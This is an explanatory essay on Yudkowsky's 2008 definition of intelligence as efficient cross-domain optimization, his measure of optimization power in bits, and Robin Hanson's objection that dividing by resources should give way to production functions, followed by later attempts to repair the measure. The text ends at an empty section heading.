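# Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, and Hanson's objections

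## The 2008 exchange and the definition it was about

In October 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI), proposed on the blog Overcoming Bias that intelligence be defined as efficient cross-domain optimization. By this definition, a system is intelligent to the degree that it can steer events toward outcomes it prefers, in many different kinds of situations, while using few resources. The definition does not depend on consciousness, language or resemblance to humans, and Yudkowsky applied it to people, chess computers, beavers and natural selection. Robin Hanson, an economist and the blog's other main author, objected almost immediately to how it treated resources, and the two argued about it for several days. Two weeks later they began a longer and better-known dispute over how quickly an AI system could improve itself.

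### The blog, its authors and the posts

Overcoming Bias started in November 2006 as a group blog about how people might believe more of what is true, despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and a tendency to assume they have already corrected for both. It was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford that closed in 2024. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice from the month of the launch, lists Hanson, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the founders. A few dozen people wrote for the blog, but according to its *About* page, Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, and the topics drifted well beyond bias. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky left for a new sister site, Less Wrong.

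Hanson taught economics at George Mason University in Virginia and had worked since 1988 on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* also lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and Yudkowsky joked that he would ignore this AI background for a moment and treat Hanson as an economist. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Cato Unbound's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he worked there on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that are good for people, and on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system redesigns itself and then uses its improved abilities to do so again. Anyone who argues that a machine's intelligence could rise steeply needs to say what intelligence is,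 and Yudkowsky regarded the definition as "an important sub-issue" of his standing disagreement with Hanson about the future of AI.

Yudkowsky published his first sketch of the definition in *Optimization* on 13 September 2008. He expected readers to ask what he meant by "intelligence", so he summarized his view of optimization. The post already contains the central idea, which is to ask how small a target a process can hit among all the possible outcomes. He wrote that "Intelligence, in other words, is efficient optimization", and added the word "cross-domain" later.

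Yudkowsky returned to the subject in late October, when he was posting daily. On 27 October, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) set out the measure in ten numbered points, the last of which is only the new definition. Hanson commented that it was not yet clear how this differed from wealth and power, which also let people reach goals that were unlikely beforehand. Yudkowsky replied that the next day's post would address this. That post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (28 October), states the definition in full.

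Hanson answered that dividing by resources made little sense and that Yudkowsky should think in terms of a production function, which economists use to describe how output on a task depends on the amount of each input and on the features of the producer. The number of loaves a bakery makes, for example, depends on its flour, its ovens, its hours of labor and the way it organizes the work. On 29 October Yudkowsky replied with *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), in which he explained what he wanted from a definition and asked Hanson, or any other economist, to show how production theory could do better. One of his worries concerned fungible goods, which are interchangeable unit for unit. Computing cycles are fungible, but ideas mostly are not, since a second copy of a file adds almost nothing to the first. Hanson then asked in return, as Yudkowsky understood him, what use a general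 concept of intelligence would be in economics. Yudkowsky answered on 30 October with *Intelligence in Economics*.

The larger dispute, over "foom" (a sudden rise in an AI system's abilities as it improves itself), began on 12 November, when Hanson posted about an imaginary company whose tools improve one another. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects that argument, begins with the November post and omits the October ones. Its readers therefore encounter the word "optimization" without the exchange in which the two men argued over how to measure it.

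### The definition and its three parts

The outcome space is the set of all outcomes possible in a situation. A preference ordering ranks those outcomes from worse to better, but does not measure how much better one is than another. Optimization power measures how improbable it would have been to get an outcome at least as good as the actual one if nothing had been steering. Yudkowsky counts it in bits, where each bit is one halving of probability. Suppose a single switch decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it is set. A person who forces the switch into the right one of its two positions has exerted one bit of optimization power. Twenty bits would be enough to reach an outcome with a probability of about one in a million.

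Optimization, in this sense, means steering toward an outcome, which is different from having a large effect. An asteroid on course for Earth would have an enormous effect, but it doesn't steer. Given enough lead time, a can of black paint might deflect it as well as a nuclear weapon would, and the asteroid would not move itself back or paint its other side to cancel the change. A tiger does steer. It follows a person who runs, and it waits below a person who climbs a tree, so many different actions by the prey lead to the same end.

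The tiger's steering fails completely when somebody returns with a tank or poisoned meat, because natural selection did not shape it to deal with either. Such failures are why Yudkowsky's definition includes "cross-domain". His main example of a system that lacks this quality is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined hundreds of millions of moves per second and was extremely good at steering a chessboard toward positions in which it had won, but it could do nothing else. If the rules had let Kasparov win by any means, he could have kicked the machine off the table, which takes very little optimization compared with playing grandmaster chess. Deep Blue could neither have foreseen nor resisted the kick, because it operated only in the domain of chess.

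Animals show the same narrowness. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither builds what the other does. A human can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. Yudkowsky treats "cross-domain" as a matter of degree and does not think humans are general without limit. He cites the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no method of search or learning beats all others across every possible world, and he remarks that people are better at throwing spears than at writing computer programs. Humans stand out because they learn whole new domains by observation, provided that the domains are lawful and not too complicated.

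The efficiency requirement in Yudkowsky's definition keeps evolution by natural selection from counting as a great intelligence. Evolution is powerful enough to have built the bee, the beaver and the human brain. Its range is also wide, because it can optimize any chain of cause and effect that runs from a gene to the number of descendants its carrier leaves. But it gets its results by running millions of real experiments on living organisms. Yudkowsky cites the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student could do in an hour what evolution could not do in a billion years. The student can reason about whole classes of possibilities at once instead of having to try the cases, as evolution does. Yudkowsky concludes that, by human standards, evolution is the limiting case of design with zero intelligence.

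Yudkowsky thinks that producing humans does not make evolution efficient, because the efficiency with which people pursue their own goals belongs to the people. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers could not play chess at its standard, and nobody credits them with its skill. People's goals also differ from evolution's, which come down to leaving copies of genes.

So the definition needs the word "efficient", and a measure of intelligence has to account for the resources a system uses. Yudkowsky had once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensor bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint about programmers who counted lines of code as lines produced when they should have counted them as lines spent. Memory and processing power are also resources spent, so they should count against a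 system's score rather than add to it. Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization power and dividing it by the resources used.

In the next sentence, Yudkowsky offered an alternative that later discussion has mostly passed over. Instead of dividing, one could ask how much prior optimization it took to get the same result from equal or fewer resources. Less Wrong readers worked through the old posts again in 2012, and the one-line summary accompanying *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* describes this as the optimization somebody had to do on the system beforehand. On that reading, a chess program that matches its rival on a slower computer scores higher because a design that good is harder to find. Yudkowsky did not choose between the two versions or give a worked example of either.

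With the three parts in place, Yudkowsky proposed that "efficient cross-domain optimization" was "necessary and sufficient" to convey the wisest meaning of "intelligence", provided that one first stops ranking solutions by how impressive they look to a human. People look at a butterfly and infer an intelligent designer because they do not see the long, wasteful trial and error behind it. In the September post, he had applied the phrase "necessary and sufficient" to the notion of a powerful optimization process, which he considered enough for any discussion of whether an AI could help or harm humanity on a global scale. The two claims are compatible but concern different quantities. Raw optimization power determines how much a system can do to people, and an AI that needed a continent's worth of computers to reach its power would be no less dangerous for its inefficiency. He reserved "intelligence"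 for how efficiently a system uses its resources.

### What Yudkowsky wanted from a definition

Parts of Yudkowsky's formula had appeared in earlier definitions. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he reviews 71 definitions compiled by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He dismisses the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists as black boxes with human parts inside, and prefers the 18 from AI researchers. Legg and his colleague Marcus Hutter had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is close to "cross-domain". The inventor Ray Kurzweil had included limited resources in his definition, and Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had written of quickly finding an adequate solution in an immense search space. Yudkowsky saw the measurement in bits as his own addition.

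He then gave eight criteria, lettered A to H, for his choice of definition, and explained the early ones by comparison with flight. A definition should separate function from form (A). The Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's, does not do this. It is like the rule that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, which is true but doesn't help anyone build an airplane. A definition should also give quantities (B), because an engineer needs to calculate lift and know how far the machine is from flying. And it should not be specific to humans (C), which rules out IQ tests. An IQ test is like a "Fly-Q" score standardized on the average pigeon, which would not have helped the Wright brothers.

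Criterion D needs more explanation, and much of the later argument depends on it. Decision theory measures how good an outcome is to an agent by its utility, but average utility cannot be used to compare the intelligence of agents with different goals, as Yudkowsky wanted to do. This is because a utility function has no fixed zero or unit. Adding 3 to every value, or multiplying every value by 5, leaves the agent's preferences and choices unchanged, so an agent that scores 10 could equally well score 13 or 50. Average utility can still be used to compare a system with itself on different days, as long as its goals do not change. One attraction of basing the measure on preference rankings is that they have no units.

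Under criterion E, an observer should be able to recognize intelligence without assuming in advance what a system wants, or that it wants anything, so the observer has to infer any preference ranking. If the observer may invent preferences after the event, any outcome can look like successful planning. Yudkowsky's example is the hypothesis that the lottery "wanted" the numbers 6-39-45-46-48-36 to come up on 28 October 2008, in which case it hit a target of one in many millions. His remedy is to start with a low probability for complicated desires like that one and a higher probability for simple ones, and to credit a system with goals only where doing so helps to predict what it will do next. Hanson had raised this point under the September post, saying that without some such restriction any behavior might count as optimizing something, though the problem seemed to cause little trouble in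 practice. Yudkowsky answered that most things people find it useful to describe as optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than anyone watches them.

Under criterion F, a definition of intelligence must account for creative shortcuts. A chess rating measures how well a player does within the rules, but real life has no rule against moves like taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand, so a definition that ignores such moves is too narrow.

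On G, Yudkowsky writes that it would be nice to have an operational test that yields an actual score, but that this wish conflicts strongly with D and F, and that his own definition "essentially tosses this out the window". He does not explain the conflict, but a test has to settle beforehand what counts as success and which moves are allowed, and D and F require leaving both open. Nobody can compute optimization power for a real-world problem. Yudkowsky had already conceded this in both of his earlier posts on the measure, so Hanson's objections did not force the concession. He defends the measure by comparing it with probability theory. Nobody can carry out an exact Bayesian update (the ideal revision of one's beliefs in light of new evidence) over all hypotheses about the world either, yet people can use the ideal to understand what their rougher methods are meant to approximate. He expected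 there to be many ways to "take a stab at" measuring optimization power in the same spirit.

The final criterion, H, checks a definition against common sense. On a panel with Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had argued that no machine could properly be called intelligent. Fed up, Yudkowsky asked whether that included a program that rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology, flew to Alpha Centauri and put up a Dyson sphere, a shell around a star that captures its energy. Under this criterion, a good definition should give such a program a very high score, but should not give one to anything that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

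Yudkowsky expected production functions to have problems mainly with D and E. An economist who writes a production function for a bakery already knows that the bakery is trying to make bread.

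## Measuring optimization power in bits

Calculating optimization power takes two ingredients: a preference ordering and a baseline measure, which gives each outcome the weight it would have if nothing were steering. First, rank every outcome in the outcome space from worst to best, and give each one a weight under the baseline measure. Then add up the weight of the outcome that actually happened and of every outcome that ranks at least as high. Divide that sum by the total weight of all outcomes. The result is the probability of doing this well by chance, and the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal is the optimization power in bits. For an achieved outcome x:

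OP(x) = log₂ (total weight of all outcomes ÷ weight of outcomes at least as good as x)

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, all with equal weight. A system that achieves the best outcome gets log₂(8/1), or 3 bits, because only one of the eight outcomes is at least that good. The second-best outcome earns log₂(8/2), or 2 bits, and the fourth-best earns 1 bit. The worst outcome earns 0 bits, because all eight outcomes are at least that good.

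Suppose instead that the best outcome had a baseline probability of one half, and that the other seven shared the remaining half equally. Achieving the best outcome would then count as only 1 bit of optimization, and achieving the second best would count as about 0.8. The system may have done the same thing as in the first case, but it scores lower here because things would probably have gone well without it.

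The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky remarks in *Measuring Optimization Power* that someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also lets scores on independent problems be added. A system that hits a one-in-four target (2 bits) and a one-in-eight target (3 bits) has hit a joint target of one in 32, which is 5 bits.

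Adding scores in this way raises a machine's total each time it repeats the same job, even if the machine has not become more powerful. A commenter on the post gave the example of a device that solves a puzzle with eight states, which scores 3 bits the first time and another 3 the second. The commenter suggested calling the total the optimization "pressure" exerted, and reserving "power" for the average pressure the device could be expected to exert on one occasion.

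### Choosing the baseline

Yudkowsky's standard example of an optimized object is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a car, so if every arrangement counts equally, the Corolla's designers hit an astronomically small target, even though better cars are possible. If the outcome space contains only running vehicles, the Corolla scores far fewer bits, because every alternative it is compared with already works as a vehicle.

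Yudkowsky used the same point to explain why people are hard to impress. When people judge a solution, they assign a high baseline probability to whatever seems obvious to them, so they give an obvious solution almost no credit, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He thought this was one reason people said AI had made no progress, since they were measuring it against a baseline that already assumed human intelligence.

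Yudkowsky defined the baseline as the probabilities that would hold without optimization, but gave no procedure for finding them. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) was more explicit, saying that the baseline can be what an observer expects to happen if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. A score of 2 bits then means that an outcome at least as good had a one in four chance of happening under the baseline.

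With this baseline, the score depends on the surroundings as well as the system. One reader commented on the post that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same person with the same wish would earn more bits in the desert. That seems right, but the reader complained that finding the correct default probabilities was then "the entire problem". Anyone who knew how likely a taco was to turn up in each place would already know most of what they were supposed to learn from the measure about how hard the task is.

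Another reader worried that optimization would disappear for an observer who knew everything, since someone who understands a program completely knows where it will end up and is not surprised by the result. The reply was that the surprise should be measured assuming there is no optimizer. An engineer who is certain that a robot will tidy a room can still ask how likely the room was to become tidy by itself.

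But it isn't always clear what "no optimizer" means. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2012 that a full description of an outcome includes whether the optimizer exists, so a tidy room with a robot in it and a tidy room without one are, strictly speaking, different outcomes. To compare them, someone has to decide which differences to ignore, and Yudkowsky's formula does not specify which.

### Why rarity, and how to infer a preference

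Rarity, unlike average utility, can be compared between agents with different goals. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants poems can both hit a one-in-a-million target. Rarity also corrects for easy successes, since an outcome worth 80 on an agent's scale deserves little credit if most outcomes are worth 80 or more.

Rankings are not enough when actions have uncertain results. Yudkowsky said in *Optimization* that judging a gamble requires a utility function, and he proposed counting how many possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen one. This makes the observer's beliefs part of the measurement. If the agent understands the world better than the observer does, the observer will underrate its plans. The main sign of this would be that the agent's plans keep turning out better than the observer expected.

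In either case the observer needs to know what the agent prefers. Yudkowsky infers this using the minimum message length principle, a version of Occam's razor according to which the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest total description. The observer first states what the system wants and how powerful it is, which adds length but should shorten the description of everything the system does afterwards. If the total is no shorter, there is no point in describing the system as an optimizer.

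For example, any particular sequence of 30 coin flips is improbable, but saying that a mind wanted exactly that sequence doesn't shorten its description. Stating the desire means spelling out the sequence, which takes 30 bits, the same as reporting the flips. The claim that a mind was involved takes additional bits.

Saying that a coin that always lands heads "wants to land heads" adds nothing, because "it always lands heads" is just as short and predicts just as well. Talk of goals becomes useful when an observer cannot predict a system's steps but can predict where they lead, even after disturbing the system along the way. For example, Deep Blue's opponent could foresee that it would win without being able to foresee its moves.

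Yudkowsky also used the message-length test to answer Hanson's worry that, without a narrow prior over preferences, any behavior might count as optimizing something. A preference passes only if it makes some future outcomes more surprising than others. Beyond that, Yudkowsky thought an observer would need only a suspicion that preferences stay stable, even for aliens or evolution. He added that things of the same kind, such as humans, often have similar preferences, so an observer usually has some idea of them beforehand.

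This is a good answer to the objection that preferences can be invented after the event. One commenter asked whether a person who flips a switch to save the world could equally well be trying to emit the photon of waste heat that the operation releases. A photon-maximizer would surely find better ways to produce photons, so the hypothesis makes bad predictions about what the person does next. Hanson's point still has some force when there are few observations. The length of a message depends on its language, and a language that makes some desires quick to state is itself a prior over preferences. More observations make the choice of language matter less, but a single outcome may not be enough to outweigh it.

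A high score is also weaker evidence of an optimizer than it seems. Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimization processes. A commenter compared this to a well-known mistake with p-values, which is to ask how improbable a result is under one hypothesis but not how probable it is under the other. Suppose that any optimizer that could affect some system would exert at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome has less than one chance in a thousand of arising by luck, yet it would be evidence against an optimizer, because an optimizer would have done much better.

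### Small targets that are easy to hit

Legg raised what I think is the most damaging objection within days of the September post. A tiny target in an enormous space can be trivial to find if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope leading to the best point, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes are misleading.

Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of finding the point closest to zero in a space with any number of dimensions. With 1,024 possible values for each coordinate, the best point scores 1,000 bits in 100 dimensions and 2,000 bits in 200. A program that sets every coordinate to zero solves both problems, though nobody would call it a powerful mind.

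*Counting Arguments and AI* makes the same point about evolution. The landscape of possible organisms has to be smooth enough for natural selection to move uphill, but its size does not matter. The landscape has structure because organisms that work tend to resemble other organisms that work.

Yudkowsky replied that Legg was asking about difficulty, which depends on the observer. A sufficiently brilliant programmer might find writing Deep Blue as easy as computing the Fibonacci sequence, but the program would play chess just as well. Deep Blue's programmers made one large effort and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. The machine still had to steer each game, so he thought Kasparov should be compared with Deep Blue, not its programmers. Similarly, people regulate their heartbeat without noticing any effort, although their bodies are optimizing continuously.

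He also suggested that a different baseline could represent difficulty. Someone looking for lost keys starts with the likeliest places. If the baseline gave those places more weight, a solution in an obvious place would count for fewer bits. But he warned that an observer who adjusts the weights this way brings their own intelligence into the problem.

Legg replied that most of this was familiar from his own work on defining machine intelligence, and that it did not change the fact that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could earn a massive score. Yudkowsky had introduced the measure as a way "to quantify the power of a mind or mindlike process", so a high score should indicate a powerful mind.

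Legg was right on this narrower point. Separating power from difficulty shows that the measure can be consistent, but it also means that we can infer little about a mind from the number of bits it achieves on one problem. By October Yudkowsky had told Hanson that he did not directly equate intelligence with bits of raw optimization power in an arbitrary domain. His definition has to connect the two through its other parts, efficiency and cross-domain scope. Difficulty can also have its own measure, and Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter set out to provide one in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*

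A commenter called Toby, whose account is that of the philosopher Toby Ord, illustrated the objection with two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighboring bits may differ, so the only solutions are all ones and all zeros. Two solutions out of 2^10,000,000 possible outputs give a score of 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Many more outputs qualify, so success earns fewer bits, even though this task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve.

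Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because people instantly see a short program that solves it. (He called it the "alternating-bits problem", the reverse of what Ord had described, but this does not affect the argument.) A mind that could not see the pattern might struggle with every bit, but might find it very easy to sing MP3s. If both minds had to submit random guesses to a black box that answered only yes or no, the first task really would be harder.

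That is true, but the standard of difficulty is a special one. It counts outcomes equally, so it measures how hard a task would be for a blind guesser, and hardly any optimizer guesses blindly. Another commenter suggested a baseline that avoids this without relying on what humans find obvious. It weights each output by the chance that a randomly chosen computer program would produce it, so outputs with short programs get high weight. A string of 10 million zeros would then score very few bits, and the song would probably score higher. However, someone must choose the programming language, and nobody can compute these weights exactly.

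The third objection concerns an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin not land heads on its next flip. The baseline probability of success is about one half, so the AI can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere to power an endless search for evidence that the coin survived.

The AI's score is low partly because the measure counts steering toward a goal, not the size of the effects, and the AI achieved only a modest goal. But Yudkowsky had also said that the notion of a powerful optimization process was all one needed to discuss whether an AI could harm humanity, and this AI takes apart a solar system with a score of 1. One can recover the missing bits by scoring the Dyson sphere as a means to an end. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he described a Corolla as optimized although people attach little value to the car for its own sake, and when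 he said that a visitor could recognize superconducting cables as good engineering without knowing what aliens used the electricity for. An AI's score on its final goal therefore does not limit what it can do along the way, so assessing the danger also requires looking at its intermediate goals.

### Attempts to repair the measure

Most later work has tried to make the measure sensitive to how much better one outcome is than another. Under the original measure, the second best of three equally likely outcomes always scores about 0.58 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

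mattmacdermott tried replacing the share of baseline probability with a share of baseline utility, counted upward from the worst outcome. The revised score asks how much of that utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Counting from the worst outcome removes the arbitrary zero and unit, but makes the score depend on outcomes that cannot happen. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The best accounts for four sevenths of the total, which is about 0.8 bits. Now add a fourth outcome with zero probability and a utility of minus one million. The best outcome's share falls to about a third, and its score rises to nearly 1.6 bits.

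The post describes the flaw differently, saying that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low. But under the post's own formula, the score approaches the one that Yudkowsky's measure gives, and the information about utilities is lost. Either way, the repair fails, because adding an impossible outcome should not change the measure of how much a system has achieved.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also examines an approach by John Wentworth, who showed how to convert a utility function into a probability distribution so that maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the expected length of a message. The result is in bits, but each extra bit is just one extra unit of utility. Multiplying all the utilities by 5 doesn't change the agent's choices, but it makes the difference in bits between two actions five times as large.

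In August 2023 a follow-up to that post stated the difficulty as a formal result. It assumes a finite set of outcomes, a utility function, a default probability distribution and the distribution that results from the agent's action. It imposes six requirements on the measure. The measure must change continuously, and must stay the same if all utilities are multiplied by a positive number or if a constant is added to them. It must be zero when the action leaves expected utility unchanged, and must rise whenever expected utility rises. If an agent randomizes between two actions, the agent's score must be the weighted average of the two actions' scores.

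The theorem shows that a measure meets all six requirements only if it is expected utility, rescaled so that the default is zero. One example is the gain in expected utility divided by the utility difference between two fixed outcomes. The requirements therefore allow a measure to exist, but they almost rule out one that provides more information than expected utility already does, although a cleverer choice of scale remains possible.

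Yudkowsky's measure avoids this problem by violating three of the requirements, including the one that a higher expected utility must mean a higher score. With the utilities 0, 3 and 4 again, an action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and earns 0.58 bits. A coin toss between the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of only 2 but earns 0.79 bits on average. This ranking is plainly wrong for choosing between gambles, but it is less clear whether that is a defect in a measure of optimization. One participant in the 2023 discussion argued that optimization only means moving up an ordering, and that only agents that choose between uncertain prospects need utilities.

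Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the averaging requirement instead. His measure scores an action by the smallest shift in probabilities away from the default that would have achieved an equally good expected utility, so any further shift adds nothing to the score. A matching rule gives negative scores to actions that make things worse. The measure satisfies the other five requirements, but an action's score is no longer the average of bits assigned to individual outcomes.

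Using only rankings makes it hard to measure optimization that continues over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that ranks cannot meaningfully be added up from one moment to the next. A system can be judged by its worst or median moment instead, but the choice is arbitrary and changes which system looks best. *Defining optimization*, an undated statement of a research problem in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are), reports that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, although people tend to feel they know one when they see it.

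## Dividing by resources, and Hanson's alternative

Hanson's point about wealth and power was that even a perfect measure of optimization power would not separate clever people from rich ones. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* replied that wealth lets people outsource intelligence, since anyone who buys an iPhone is buying the work of the engineers who designed it. That may explain where the optimization came from, but the engineers' work would still count toward the buyer's measured optimization power.

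Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now achieve far more than Einstein. The advantage comes from knowing of an action that would not occur to Einstein (logging in with that password), not from social rank or physical force. Yet nobody would call the idiot more intelligent.

Yudkowsky answered Hanson by requiring efficiency. A better general can win with fewer troops, but when two equally intelligent opponents have unequal resources, the richer one usually wins. Dividing by resources adjusts for this difference. An idiot who buys a mansion with a hundred million dollars then shows little intelligence, because almost anyone with that much money could do it.

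This works only if the observer counts the fortune as a resource. An observer who counted only what the idiot knew would find that a dozen characters had produced a mansion, and would judge the idiot astonishingly efficient. Division also doesn't solve the opposite case, raised by another reader, of a brilliant program on a computer that cannot affect the outside world. The program steers nothing, so its score is zero whatever resources it uses.

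### Hanson's production function

Hanson's verdict on the division was "This really won't do." The production function he proposed instead has the form:

output on a task = F(inputs, features)

For a chess program, the inputs might be processor time and memory, and the features would include its search method. The marginal product of an input is the partial derivative of F with respect to that input, or roughly the extra output from a little more of it with the other inputs held fixed. Someone who knows the whole function can work out what the system would do with any budget, so they don't need to summarize its efficiency in one ratio.

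Hanson modeled this on research into how people's output varies with IQ and with the task, both when other inputs are at ordinary levels and when they vary a lot. He said that even that research was hard, and that he didn't know how to extend it to arbitrary systems. When Yudkowsky pressed him, he added that "dividing by the resources used" made little sense even if one measured output in bits.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky compares a mind that achieves 40 bits of optimization using a trillion computing operations with one that achieves 80 bits using two trillion. Dividing bits by operations gives both minds the same score, 40 bits per trillion operations. But each bit halves the size of the target, so the second mind hits a target about a trillion times rarer with only twice the computing. Yudkowsky thought the second mind was probably much better designed.

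Comparing these minds with random guessing makes the difference clearer. The best of n random guesses typically scores about log₂(n) bits, so the best of a trillion guesses should score about 40. If each guess took one operation, the first mind would do no better than chance. Two trillion guesses would reach only about 41 bits, while the second mind reaches 80.

The ratio also falls when the guesser keeps guessing. A thousand guesses yield about 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per guess, and a million yield about 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per guess. The guesser has found a better answer by the same method, but its measured intelligence has dropped by a factor of 500.

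Nor does the ratio give a stable ranking of two systems. Suppose that mind A achieves 10·log₂(n) bits from n units of computing, and mind B achieves √n bits. (These curves are invented, but the shape of A's is realistic. As Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, pointed out, a fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing to make linear gains in how far ahead it searches.)

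| Units of computing | A's bits | B's bits | A's gain from one more unit | B's gain from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 123 | 71 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 199 | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 |

Mind A is far ahead at 100 units, and mind B is far ahead at a million. Their curves cross at about 20,500 units, so which mind is more efficient depends on the resource budget.

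Yudkowsky objected that a partial derivative also divides, since it is marginal output over marginal resource. He asked whether this was "so much less naive" than dividing the totals. The middle row of the table suggests that the two measures are useful for different choices. At 5,000 units, A still has the better total and the better ratio, but an extra unit does more for B. Someone choosing between the minds as they are should take A, while someone with a little more computing to give away should give it to B. A single marginal product summarizes a mind no better than a single ratio does, but Hanson proposed using the function that both come from.

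Dividing by resources is harmless when output rises in proportion to them. If the first mind in Yudkowsky's example solved two independent 40-bit problems, one after the other, it would score 80 bits for two trillion operations, like the second mind. The ratio would be the same for doing an ordinary job twice as for doing one extraordinary job.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that scalability might be part of intelligence. Nobody knows how each of the two minds would perform with the other's resources, or whether a human mind could use ten times its memory or function with half its computing power. A mind that makes good use of whatever resources it has might deserve a higher rating than one that does better with one particular amount.

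### Yudkowsky's reply and what he conceded

Yudkowsky doubted that economists' tools would carry over from economies to minds. Dividing by resources works well when they are interchangeable, as many are in a mass-production economy, but the products of thought are mostly one of a kind. He asked how much resource a writer uses when drawing on a thousand unique memories to write a unique essay.

Economists can compare unlike things by their market prices. Yudkowsky replied that this "just palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds", and that a society with stupid hedge funds will have stupid valuations. Nor can anyone use an economy's own prices to measure how smart the whole economy is, because a smarter system might value the same resources quite differently. An economist can leave valuation to traders, but an AI designer is trying to build something that does the trader's job. Hanson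 answered that markets do help people group and measure inputs, and that without them Yudkowsky would have even more trouble deciding what to divide by.

A creative mind is also hard to measure because it may skip the tasks that an economist is measuring. An analyst might rate a delivery company by parcels carried per driver, but that measure would no longer work if somebody found a way to make the goods at the customer's house. In Yudkowsky's more extreme example, an AI or an economy might do away with money altogether, leaving no prices for its inputs and outputs.

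He also considered a principle from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which seemed to offer a way to value resources within a single mind. Suppose an AI can move memory freely between planning and vision. It should keep moving memory from one to the other until no move would raise its expected utility. At that point, the last unit of memory is worth the same in both uses, and expected utility serves as a common measure of value for everything the AI does.

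This resource balance principle helps a designer compare algorithms within an AI that already follows it, but it doesn't help an outside observer. If a mind would rather have two units of processing than one unit of memory, the observer can't tell whether memory is worth twice as much or the mind is twice as bad at using processors. To rule out the second explanation, the observer would have to assume that the mind allocates its resources well, which is part of what the measure was supposed to determine.

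These are good objections to taking prices for granted, but they also apply to the ratio. Adding memory, processing and time into "total resources" requires a rate of exchange between them, and Yudkowsky had none to offer. He admitted this, calling division by resources "a very naive method" and "handwaving" that told people to pay attention to resources but that nobody could turn into a single useful figure.

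Yudkowsky wanted to keep the judgment that natural selection is less intelligent than human engineers. Given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, he argued, engineers would produce things far superior to anything in biology. This compares the two at equal resources, so it ranks them without division but doesn't give either a number. Yudkowsky said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, a ranking in which some pairs cannot be compared. A mind that achieved 20·log₂(n) bits would rank above mind A, since it does better at every budget above one unit. A and B would have no ranking relative to each other, because each does better at some budgets. With several resources there would be more such pairs, since one mind may need less memory and another less time.

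### Whether production functions meet his conditions

One of the four conditions Yudkowsky attached to his challenge to economists was that a better account must handle information that isn't fungible. A production function does this fairly well, because economists can include a particular database as an input that is either present or absent, and compare the output with and without it. Such an input has no marginal product, because nobody can add slightly more of it, but an experimenter can still observe the difference it makes.

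Two more of Yudkowsky's conditions repeat his criteria D and E (comparing systems with different goals, and inferring those goals by observation), and production theory alone meets neither. But Hanson had allowed for output in bits, and a production function with that output can handle different goals as well as Yudkowsky's measure does, although it has the same problems with baselines and easy targets.

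Finally, an account must not assume how a mind divides up its work or what its internal resources should be worth. Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson meant to break a system into subunits and diagram what passes between them. A production function doesn't require this, since an economist can plot a factory's output against its total labor and electricity without examining how the factory works internally.

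Measuring optimization in bits is compatible with using production functions. Hanson objected only to Yudkowsky's next step, dividing the bits by the resources used, and he was right. Together, bits and production functions still don't give a single score for a mind, but Yudkowsky had stopped expecting one.

Yudkowsky ended by warning that all data on the market value of IQ come from differences among humans. He asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. A curve fitted to human workers may be useless for minds outside the human range.

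### What counts as a resource

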